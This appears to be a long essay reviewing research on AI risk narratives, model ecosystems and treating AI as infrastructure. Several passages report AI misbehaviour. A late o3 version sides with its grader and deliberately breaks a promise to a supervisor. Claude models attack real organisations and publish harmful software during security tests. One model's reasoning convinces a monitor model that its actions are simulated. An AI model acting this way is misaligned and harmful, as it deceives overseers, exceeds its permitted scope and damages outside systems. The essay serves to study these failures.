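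Critics of takeover research often say that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

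The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. One result fit the distraction hypothesis. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment found no significant effect.

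This is good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about institutions, where attention is scarcer. A participant can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but an agency with twenty inspectors cannot send all twenty to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention. Five headlines also add little exposure, since even the control group had already lived through a year or more of news about ChatGPT.

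Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) doubt that extinction stories hold the public's attention. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and cannot see themselves in the stories, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for campaigning organisations, so they have a practical interest in which message works. If they are right, the critics have overestimated how much extinction stories compete for attention, at least among the general public.

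### Descriptions that make AI sound human

The critics also object to language that presents AI as a being with a will of its own. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read passages that described AI in more or less human terms. Some passages were about language models and others about recommendation systems, such as the programs that pick the next video. The questions covered who should be held responsible for harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, and whether it would replace human work. Any immediate effects on opinion were modest.

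Descriptions can still change how people see a particular product. Presenting a language model as a companion affects which mental capacities people attribute to it, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) links how people react to AI with whether they picture it as autonomous or sentient. But the critics' case needs an effect on decisions such as how governments should regulate AI, and someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings may hold any view about that.

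### Robots as a common outsider

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues complained that the word "humanity" hides who gains from AI and who loses. Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, looked for a benefit in thinking of humans as one group. People tend to favour their own group, and the boundaries of that group can move. Next to a robot, a Christian and a Muslim may notice that they both eat, sleep and bleed. Jackson and colleagues call the resulting sense of closeness to all humans "panhumanism", and ran six studies with about 3,000 people to see whether robots produce it.

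In one study, 323 people read an article saying either that robots were taking over human jobs or that automation was a fad. Those who read about robots taking jobs scored about a fifth of a standard deviation lower on three measures of prejudice, though one of the differences was not statistically significant. In another study, 729 people played the treasurer of an imaginary town and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 workers. When all the workers were human, Black workers got $4.67 less on average than white workers. When some were robots, the gap was $1.29. Across all the studies, the reduction in prejudice was about 0.26 standard deviations. If prejudice follows a bell curve, an average person who had been thinking about robots would be less prejudiced than roughly 60 per cent of those who hadn't.

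Some of this may come from the way the researchers asked. In a third study, participants rated how they would feel about an immigrant, or someone of another race or religion, as a politician, a surgeon or their child's spouse. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" in those roles, and they rated the human groups nearly eight points higher out of 100. People who have just rated a robot may rate an immigrant more generously by comparison without feeling any closer to immigrants. The last study avoided this problem and still found a difference of about five points, but the researchers told participants to consider how they might feel about other humans if robots became common, which hints at the answer. In the fifth study, people who wrote a short essay about robot workers identified with one more group out of twelve than the others did, but they were no less prejudiced overall.

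Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests the opposite. Jackson and colleagues also gathered data from 37 countries and found that, over 42 years, explicit prejudice had risen more where automation was fastest, partly because unemployment had risen too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears* describes research with a similar result.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that automation's effect on prejudice depends on how people picture the machines. Humanoid robots on a factory floor look like a separate group and may bring humans together. Self-checkout tills look like an economic change, and people who lose work to them may blame foreigners. This would be awkward for the critics, because the picture they reject, of machines as a separate group, would be the one that reduces prejudice. But this is only a hypothesis, and unity may have drawbacks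 too. A cashier who feels at one with all humanity, including the owner who installed the tills, may bargain less hard with that owner, though none of the six studies measured this.

### Models that learn from stories about AI

Some alignment researchers suspect that stories about hostile AI can help bring about what they describe, much as a rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by leading depositors to take their money out. The text about AI that a language model is trained on includes a great deal of science fiction and many warnings from safety researchers. When a developer then tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may behave as the AIs in those texts would. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

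Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, and they differed only in what they read about AI:

- The baseline model learned from ordinary web text, followed by a smaller amount of higher-quality text.
- For the filtered model, the researchers first removed documents about AI, or about hostile non-human minds such as HAL. This took out about 9 per cent of the web text.
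- The third model got the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behave badly.
- The fourth got the same proportion of documents in which AIs behave well.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice of two actions. In one, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from articles and textbooks about AI safety. For the 2,671 based on articles, the researchers generated matching documents, about 2,800 of each kind per scenario. They generated none for the 1,503 based on textbooks, to test whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

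| What the model read about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AIs behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AIs behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The stories of bad behaviour had the weakest effect. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 51 per cent where the documents matched the test, and had no effect where they didn't. Guessing would produce the misaligned choice half the time, so both figures are close to chance. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI does some harm, but the filter removed neutral writing as well as the frightening kind, so we can't tell which was responsible. The stories of good behaviour clearly lowered the rate, including in situations they did not cover.

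Tice and colleagues then gave all four models further training similar to a commercial chatbot's, but without the reinforcement learning that leading companies now use. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, while the model first trained on good examples did so 9 per cent of the time. The model first trained on bad examples now did better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. But some of the harm lasted when they added the bad examples only near the end of the first stage of training.

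These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and training costs allowed only one run per condition. Answering a question about designing a successor is also very different from designing one. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues that comes closer to real use. Models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. Ordinary alignment training made them behave well in chat but not when they worked as agents. The wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers trained the models on documents that broke the link between this kind of cheating and being bad.

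One reading is that the models had learned from human writing that someone who cheats is probably a bad character in other ways, and acted accordingly. The theoretical debate had left open whether a system could pick up an unwanted aim from culture. In this case, the models seem to have learned the pattern from culture, and training seems to have led them to act on it.

### What the results mean for people who write about the danger

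The critics could rightly take these experiments as proof that words about AI have consequences. But the experiments changed only how the AI in the stories behaves. In both the good and the bad stories, an AI faces a momentous choice between its developers' wishes and something else, and even the best-behaved model learned from this kind of scene, with a different ending. No model in this study was trained on text that describes AI as a network of firms, workers and machines, so the study did not test the infrastructural view.

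A more practical worry for alignment researchers is that future models may learn from online text that sets out the second species argument or describes how a model might deceive its overseers. If such writing made models dangerous, researchers could not warn about the problem without adding to it. The results suggest a way to avoid this, because many of the good stories mention the danger too. In them an AI considers a harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and does something else. Adding such documents worked better than removing text about AI, and adding them only in the last tenth of the first stage of training produced most of the benefit. The models' average score across seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 points.

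Developers are therefore best placed to act on this, because they choose the training data, while a philosopher who stopped publishing would remove only a few pages from billions. Tice and colleagues think developers might still filter out detailed accounts of how overseers monitor a model's reasoning, since these could help a model work out when someone is watching. They also report that their method did not stop models from misbehaving more widely after learning one narrow kind of bad behaviour, so developers still need other precautions besides good stories.

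### A model that sides with its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used the same sensitivity to text to measure reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores what the model produces. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever scores well will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers had to teach the model that the grader rewards something different from what the developers want.

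The researchers began with harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a more compact expression called a comprehension. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers subtracted the second copy's share of answers using comprehensions from the first copy's share. A positive difference meant that the model's choices matched the grader's preference, and a negative one meant that they matched the users'. The researchers mostly used a version of this measure based on odds, because a share that is already close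 to 0 or 100 per cent can't move much.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, but did less well with the model trained to please users. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single capability-focused training run with no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against each of its rivals: users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Preferences among those rivals changed much less, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

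The effect extended to honesty. In one task the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then has to break the promise to complete the work. The researchers trained copies of an early and a late version on documents about what the grader and the leadership wanted:

| What the documents said | Early version broke its promise | Late version broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
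| The grader rewards finishing; leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it learned from any of these documents. In one transcript that the researchers picked for illustration, it wrote that the leadership regarded lying as a failure and that the grader would only run tests. It described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out.

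These results come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and none of the o3 versions tested was the one OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked. Still, the late version of o3 behaved differently when it learned that the grader used different criteria, as a system with an aim would. This tendency grew stronger with training, although its developers had not asked for it. The experiment doesn't show whether the model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

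It is harder to say who is in conflict with whom. OpenAI's leadership runs the company that built the grader. A shop that tells its staff to put customers first but pays them by the sale has a similar problem, and nobody would call that a conflict between sales assistants and humanity. The critics can fairly say that an overseer should look first at what the company rewards. In two other models, training that rewarded cheating on tests strengthened the preference for the grader. On one measure, it rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

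Fixing the grader may not be enough, though. A model that correctly guesses what the grader checks will get full marks, so training will not penalise it, and it may stop behaving well when it thinks no grader is present. This is the part of the problem that researchers who study AI takeover care about.

### Do models take the side of other models?

If AI systems preferred one another, that would be closer to the division between humans and machines that the critics reject. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested five language models for such a preference. They collected 109 product descriptions, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film summaries, all written by people, and had language models write rival versions. A model then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, seeing each pair in both orders without being told who had written which text. Human assistants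 also chose between the texts, to check whether the machine-written ones were simply better.

When GPT-4 wrote the text, the models chose the machine-written product description 89 per cent of the time and the humans chose it 36 per cent of the time. The figures were 78 and 61 per cent for papers, and 70 and 58 per cent for films. When the older GPT-3.5 wrote the text, the gap was smaller for products and papers, and there was no gap for films.

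The comparison with people is the weak point, because only 13 human assistants took part, six for each kind of text, and they were not real shoppers or researchers. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. The results also don't suggest that the models were favouring their own kind, since they liked GPT-4's product descriptions much better than GPT-3.5's. They may have responded to a style, or marked down signs of a writer's class or nationality that machine prose lacks, a possibility Laurito and colleagues raise.

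Laurito and colleagues describe the result as possible discrimination against "humans as a class", but the first consequence they predict is a divide among people. If employers and buyers use language models to sort applications, people who can pay for a good model to write theirs will have an advantage over those who can't. In their more speculative scenario, AI agents trade mainly with one another, and human workers as a group gradually lose business. This could happen without any AI intending it, because a small preference in each of millions of transactions might be enough. Testing a single model for intent to harm people would not reveal that preference.

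### Voices inside one model

Even a single reasoning model can look like several, because it writes out long working before it answers, and the working often reads like an argument. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to ordinary chat models, including one from each of the same families. Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted signs of conversation in the working, such as questions with answers, changes of viewpoint and open disagreement. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was 35 percentage points more likely than its chat counterpart's to contain a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. In DeepSeek-R1's working for a rewrite of the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", Gemini identified seven voices, including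 an inventive one that proposed alternatives and a strict one that objected to new ideas.

The counts alone could not show that conversation helps, since harder problems might produce both more argument and more careful work. Kim and colleagues therefore split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each active in a recognisable kind of context, and found one that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in conversation. Strengthening this feature in a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1 raised its accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent on 1,024 puzzles that involve combining a few given numbers to reach a target. Weakening the feature reduced accuracy to 23.8 per cent, and strengthening randomly chosen features helped much less.

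They also trained a small model by reinforcement learning on the same kind of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers and correct format. Questions and disagreements became more common although nothing rewarded them directly. Models that had first practised on dialogues improved faster than models that had practised on monologues about the same problems. After 150 steps, one model reached 40 per cent accuracy if it had practised on dialogues and about 18 per cent if it had practised on monologues. With another model, however, the version that had practised on neither eventually caught up with the dialogue version. Strengthening the surprise feature also made the model check its results more often, so some of the benefit may come from checking, which a careful person can do alone.

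Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed, and its estimates of how many people were speaking closely followed the true numbers. This shows that Gemini can count voices in a text, but not that a reasoning model is a crowd. Gemini would presumably count several voices in one of Plato's dialogues, though Plato wrote every line. The voices in a model's working come from one set of trained numbers, appear in one shared text and are rewarded together for one final answer. None of them can withhold information from the others or leave the discussion. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the working is a discussion within a group or one mind imagining a discussion.

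What a model does after deliberating matters more to an overseer than how many voices appear in its reasoning. The late version of o3 also weighed two sides, the leadership's demand for honesty and the grader's tests, then took a single action and broke its promise.

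## Evidence from systems in use: how many AIs there are and how separate they are

The number of AIs in use depends on what one counts. Developers have published nearly two million models for anyone to download, but most of the best-known AI agents run on models from three companies. Systems can also be separate in one respect but not in another. For example, two products with rival owners may make the same mistakes.

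### One email, from the data centre to the customer

HubSpot sells software for keeping track of customers, including Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. A furniture shop, for example, might set up an agent that emails customers when a delivery date changes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records public information, as of the end of 2025, about Breeze and about ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on the web for OpenAI's users. The table shows who makes the main decisions, with a first row added for chips and data centres.

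| Layer | HubSpot Breeze | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and cloud computing | Chip makers and cloud companies | Chip makers and cloud companies |
| Base model and its further training | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Instructions and links to other software | HubSpot, through templates that the business fills in | OpenAI |
| When the agent may act without asking | The business, within HubSpot's settings | OpenAI, which requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying |
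| What the agent works on | The business, or an automatic trigger it has set | The user |

A shop that uses HubSpot's Breeze can't choose a model from another company, because Breeze supports only OpenAI's models and picks one automatically. HubSpot adds Meta's PurpleLlama as a protective layer, so a single email can depend on two rival AI companies. By default a person has to approve an agent's actions, but an agent triggered by a change to a record can run without approval. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way for users to stop a Breeze agent that is already running.

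If the email promises a refund the shop doesn't offer, the mistake may come from OpenAI's training, HubSpot's template, the shop's instructions or an error in the customer's record. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will do with Breeze, and the shop can't inspect the model. Asking whether "the AI" is aligned doesn't show who could correct the mistake. The question makes more sense for ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI controls the model, the instructions around it and the virtual computer it works on. The infrastructural view therefore adds a lot to an account of Breeze, but less to one of ChatGPT Agent.

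Even ChatGPT Agent works on websites whose owners may not want it there. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for someone is just like a human assistant fetching it. Only 7 of the 30 agents in the index publish the stable technical details that would let a website recognise them, and 6 present themselves as ordinary browsers. So nobody can count the agents working on the web by watching the traffic.

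### Nearly two million models

Published models are easier to count. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) drew the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for others to use and adapt. Training an existing model further, or compressing it to run on cheaper machines, creates a child of that model. One tree starts with IBM's language model Granite 3.1, which has 18 children, 13 of them compressed copies. The whole family has 147 members over five generations. The longest lines of descent on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

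The total exaggerates the variety because it counts every compressed copy as a separate model. The number of families is probably also too high, because Laufer and colleagues could link only models whose makers had recorded the relationship, and they had to treat two sizes of the same Qwen model as unrelated. But the site leaves out the closed models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep on their own servers.

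Models change as developers adapt them and pass them on. An adapted model's published description is on average about half as long as that of its parent, the model it was built from, and about 30 per cent of adapted models' descriptions contain wording that marks them as automatically generated. Adapted models tend to list a few languages or only English, while their parents often list many. About 15 per cent of adapted models have a different licence from their parent, usually a looser one, even where this may break the original's terms. The first developer's conditions therefore don't reliably reach people who use a version several adaptations later.

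Models adapted from the same parent also resembled one another more than they resembled the parent, which suggests that separate developers make similar changes. But Laufer and colleagues compared the models' labels and descriptions, not their behaviour. A developer could give a model a new licence and a shorter description without changing its weights, so a count of two million entries is weak evidence that the models behave in two million different ways.

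### Thirty agents and a few model families

There is less variety among finished products. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 general-purpose agents that were widely used or came from large or prominent developers. Twelve were chat applications, 5 worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build agents. The researchers report that nearly all of the agents rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. "Most" would be safer, because five of the agents come from companies incorporated in China, and the researchers also report that Chinese developers run their own models.

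The selection also favours big companies and leaves out agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis, so smaller models may be more common elsewhere. Relying on three model families also leaves more choice than relying on one. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose between model providers, so a business that is unhappy with one provider can switch without building a new agent.

Staufer and colleagues point out that a price rise, a breakdown or a new fault in one model family could affect many products at once. They also see an advantage, since evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. But testing the models is not enough, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, memory and instructions. Only four of the 30 agents came with a safety report on the agent itself.

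### Different models, the same mistakes

Three families of models would protect people better than one if they failed in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

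Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. This suggests that models with different brand names are not always different models.

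However, pupils who have never met would also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts, because exam writers include wrong answers that tempt people who half understand a subject. Mistakes in the answer key could also make good models' errors look more alike than they are, since two models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. Comparing models with people would help to show how much of the agreement is peculiar to machines. Kim and colleagues cite one such comparison, in which Wenger and Kenett found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

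To see how this could affect job seekers, Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interviews would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. If all 20 used the same model and the same job description, 75 per cent of applicants would get none. When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random, around 20 per cent got none.

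By this measure the models fell between one system and 20 independent ones. Not all of the 20 per cent were rejected because of shared error. The simulated firms all advertised the same job, so 20 careful human recruiters would also have turned down many of the same people.

Shared mistakes also matter for oversight, because an AI system that checks another is little use if it makes the same errors. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Some models gave especially inflated scores to others from the same company.

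### Who owns the layers

Different models can also have connected owners. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Project of AI", in which investors and companies try to build networks of wealth and power along with the technology. It describes technology companies consolidating control over energy, chips, computing power, base models and programming tools. The big cloud companies, which used to deal with other firms through arm's-length contracts, now partner with, invest in and buy companies at all of these layers. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, are partners as well as rivals.

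Vertesi and colleagues take the idea of "network-making power" from the sociologist Manuel Castells, who studied Rupert Murdoch's media empire. People with this power can connect money, technology and other people to suit themselves, and draw others into their plans. A cloud company could have this power without training a model, for example, if it owned part of a model developer, sold that developer computing power and controlled the software through which businesses access the developer's model.

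Vertesi and colleagues would probably object to counting AIs at all. They describe five "decoys", subjects that draw attention away from these networks while helping them to grow. The first is the question of what AI is. In 2023 many academics and civil society organisations had to present their work as being for or against AI to get funding, and arguments over how to define AI did not change where the money went.

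This is a fair warning to anyone who counts models without considering who owns them. But we can't tell from ownership which products share a fault. Two developers may share an investor but train very different models, or have no common owner and build on the same model. Vertesi and colleagues also give examples of concentrated power but don't measure it. If critics strengthen the Project of AI as much as its supporters do, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the argument. And like Mueller's "digital ecosystem", "the Project of AI" is a singular noun for companies that often fight each other.

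### Four security incidents and one testing company

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) described the first three, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added the fourth. The models were asked to find a hidden piece of data and told that the network was simulated and had no internet access. The testing company Irregular had built the exercises, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. Anthropic was most worried by the case of Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public code library. Fifteen outside systems installed the software from there.

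One explanation is a fault in the agent. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would not be acceptable if the internet were real. It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Other copies of the model were much more likely to take the same evidence as a sign of a real system when Anthropic showed it to them piece by piece.

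Researchers also restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run, with stronger hints that its surroundings were real. It acknowledged more often that it might do harm but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the exercise included it, and attacked. An internal research model eventually realised it was on the real internet and stopped, but in most reruns it continued.

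This explanation accounts for differences between models in the same situation. In a later simulation based on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. It also helps explain a separate case, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, rather than by mistake, in its own tests. The model went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

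Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all entered outside organisations' systems while Irregular, a tester all three companies had hired, was testing them. The companies train their models separately, so a fault in Anthropic's Claude does not explain why the other two had the same trouble with the same tester.

The other explanation for the incidents is a fault in how the firms, settings and instructions were arranged. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and neither noticed for months. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it puts on its public products to measure what the models could do without them. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and didn't specify which systems they were allowed to attack. In one exercise, the fictional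 target had the same name as a real website. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore called the incidents a problem in the "evaluation supply chain", not four independent model failures.

This explanation leads to fixes that don't require a better model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check before each evaluation that the exercise is properly sealed, to state which systems it includes, and to monitor every run so they can stop any that goes beyond those systems. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access may be false.

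But blaming the arrangement assumes that a model will exploit any gap it finds. Most people who realized they were breaking into a real company during a training exercise would stop, and one of the models did. The fixes also suit tests better than ordinary work, where many agents need internet access.

Anthropic's own decisions may also have contributed to the agent's fault. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on tasks such as those made impossible by a legitimate obstacle, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other did not get this practice and was also discouraged from asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the practice was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 less aligned. A choice about what customers would like therefore probably helped produce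 the behaviour attributed to the agent in the first explanation.

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to tools). By the end of August it blamed both operational security and the models. In September it concluded that the configuration error was the immediate cause but had exposed a second failure, misaligned behaviour that its pre-release checks had missed. It also admitted that it had been too quick to accept what Claude said it believed.

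The September judgement deserves more weight than the July one because it draws on far more evidence and is less flattering to Anthropic's product. Anthropic was still investigating itself, though it had also signed an agreement for an independent inquiry by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. AISI (2026), the UK institute, reached a similar view of its own case. It holds that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, but it also investigated why the model had failed to respect its limits.

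Sealing the exercises would have prevented all four incidents, and much of the harm would not have happened if the models had stopped at the first good evidence. A testing company can close a connection quickly, but only the developer can retrain the model, so the first explanation is most useful to the testing company and the second to the developer.

Neither explanation puts humans on one side and AI on the other. Automated security software removed the harmful package from the code library within an hour. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no aim beyond the exercise, but it did find that one AI can mislead another. A monitor it tried out, based on a different Claude model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about half when that reasoning was removed.

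### What present systems cannot show about future ones

Each copy of Claude was working alone in these incidents, so the lack of coordination is weak evidence about systems that can contact one another. In a separate incident at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

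Variety among models could also shrink. Developers sometimes merge two or more models into one, which joins their family trees. Merging is still rare, but Laufer and colleagues suggest that if it becomes more common, nearly all the models on Hugging Face could end up in one connected family. A flaw could then spread further. If more accurate models keep making more similar mistakes, future models may also fail together more often, however many companies make them. But competition or cheaper training could equally increase variety.

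It may also become harder to say what counts as one AI. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", in which countless models work together. Such a country might contain millions of agents that do different jobs but share one set of weights and one owner. Some researchers expect general intelligence to emerge from a similar patchwork of cooperating agents. A court deciding who should answer for a broken contract might need to count the agents, while an inspector looking for a shared flaw would count the models.

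Neither number would settle whether the agents would act together against people's wishes, which is what takeover researchers want to know. Experiments could provide some evidence by giving agents with different developers and owners the means and a reason to cooperate against their instructions. But a result for today's agents might not hold for more capable ones.

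## Proposals for treating AI as infrastructure, and what they would change

Describing AI as infrastructure matters only if it leads people to measure or do something new. Several recent proposals for doing so range from continual negotiation over the values of a health system to markets of AI agents with automatic brakes. Most would add to the training of individual models rather than replace it.

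### When something becomes infrastructure

Star and Ruhleder ask when something is infrastructure, not what infrastructure is, because a system that supports one person's work can obstruct another's. For example, the internet doesn't help a blind person communicate unless that person has a Braille terminal. They list eight properties. As well as sitting inside other arrangements, inheriting the limits of what it builds on and going unnoticed until it breaks, infrastructure has these five:

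- It supports a task without anyone having to reinvent it each time.
- It reaches beyond a single event or place.
- People learn to take it for granted as they join a community.
- It shapes working habits, and those habits shape it.
- It plugs into other tools through shared standards.

A language model that sorts emergency patients in a hospital could have all eight of Star and Ruhleder's properties of infrastructure. For instance, it would inherit the gaps in the hospital's old records, and new nurses would learn to rely on it as part of learning the job. For a researcher studying the same model in a laboratory, however, the model is the object of the work, not infrastructure, so it isn't surprising that alignment researchers focus on the model itself. Star and Ruhleder also warn that using the term "infrastructure" loosely can hide how differently groups experience a system, and can turn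 one powerful group's agenda into everybody's standard. That warning also applies to critics who call AI infrastructure.

Star and Ruhleder studied the Worm Community System, software meant to help biologists who worked on a tiny worm share gene maps, notes and news. Its designers worked closely with biologists and added features they asked for. Star and Ruhleder visited 25 laboratories and interviewed or observed more than 100 biologists. Most of those they asked liked the system, but most had not signed on. Many had trouble getting access to it, and some turned to the early World Wide Web instead.

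Star's *The Structure of Ill-Structured Solutions*, first published in 1989, had already proposed a test that would detect this kind of failure. It suggests replacing the Turing test with a "Durkheim test", named after the sociologist Émile Durkheim. In the Turing test, a machine passes if a judge who converses with it can't tell it from a person. In the Durkheim test, a community tries to use a system in its real work, and the system does well if people accept it, adapt it and find that it helps them. The biologists' software pleased the people who tried it but did badly on this test. Applying the Durkheim test doesn't require deciding whether a system is intelligent or whether it is on the side of humans.

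The result depends on which community one asks. A police force may happily adopt a program that predicts crime, while residents of the neighbourhoods it sends officers to would gladly be rid of it. The test also takes time and assumes the community can recover from failures, which is reasonable for a gene library but not for a system that could kill people the first time it goes wrong.

### Ten hospitals and one shared fault

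Suppose that ten hospitals in a city each use a different product to decide which emergency patients a doctor should see first, and each product fails on 1 per cent of nights. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same night is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to need planning for.

Now suppose all ten suppliers use the same base model, and a fault in it disables every product on 0.5 per cent of nights. Each product still fails on 1 per cent of nights overall, with its own faults accounting for the rest. If s is the chance of the shared fault and q the chance of a product's own fault, then 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q) = 0.01. With s = 0.005, q is about 0.005025. The chance that all ten fail together is s + (1 − s)q¹⁰, which is almost exactly 0.005, or one night in 200. That is nearly twice a year.

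An inspector who tests each product alone will measure a failure rate of 1 per cent in both cases. The city with the shared model even looks safer on one measure, because at least one product fails on 5.4 per cent of its nights, compared with 9.6 per cent when failures are independent. But ambulances can go to the other nine hospitals if one hospital's product fails, and they have nowhere to go if all ten fail.

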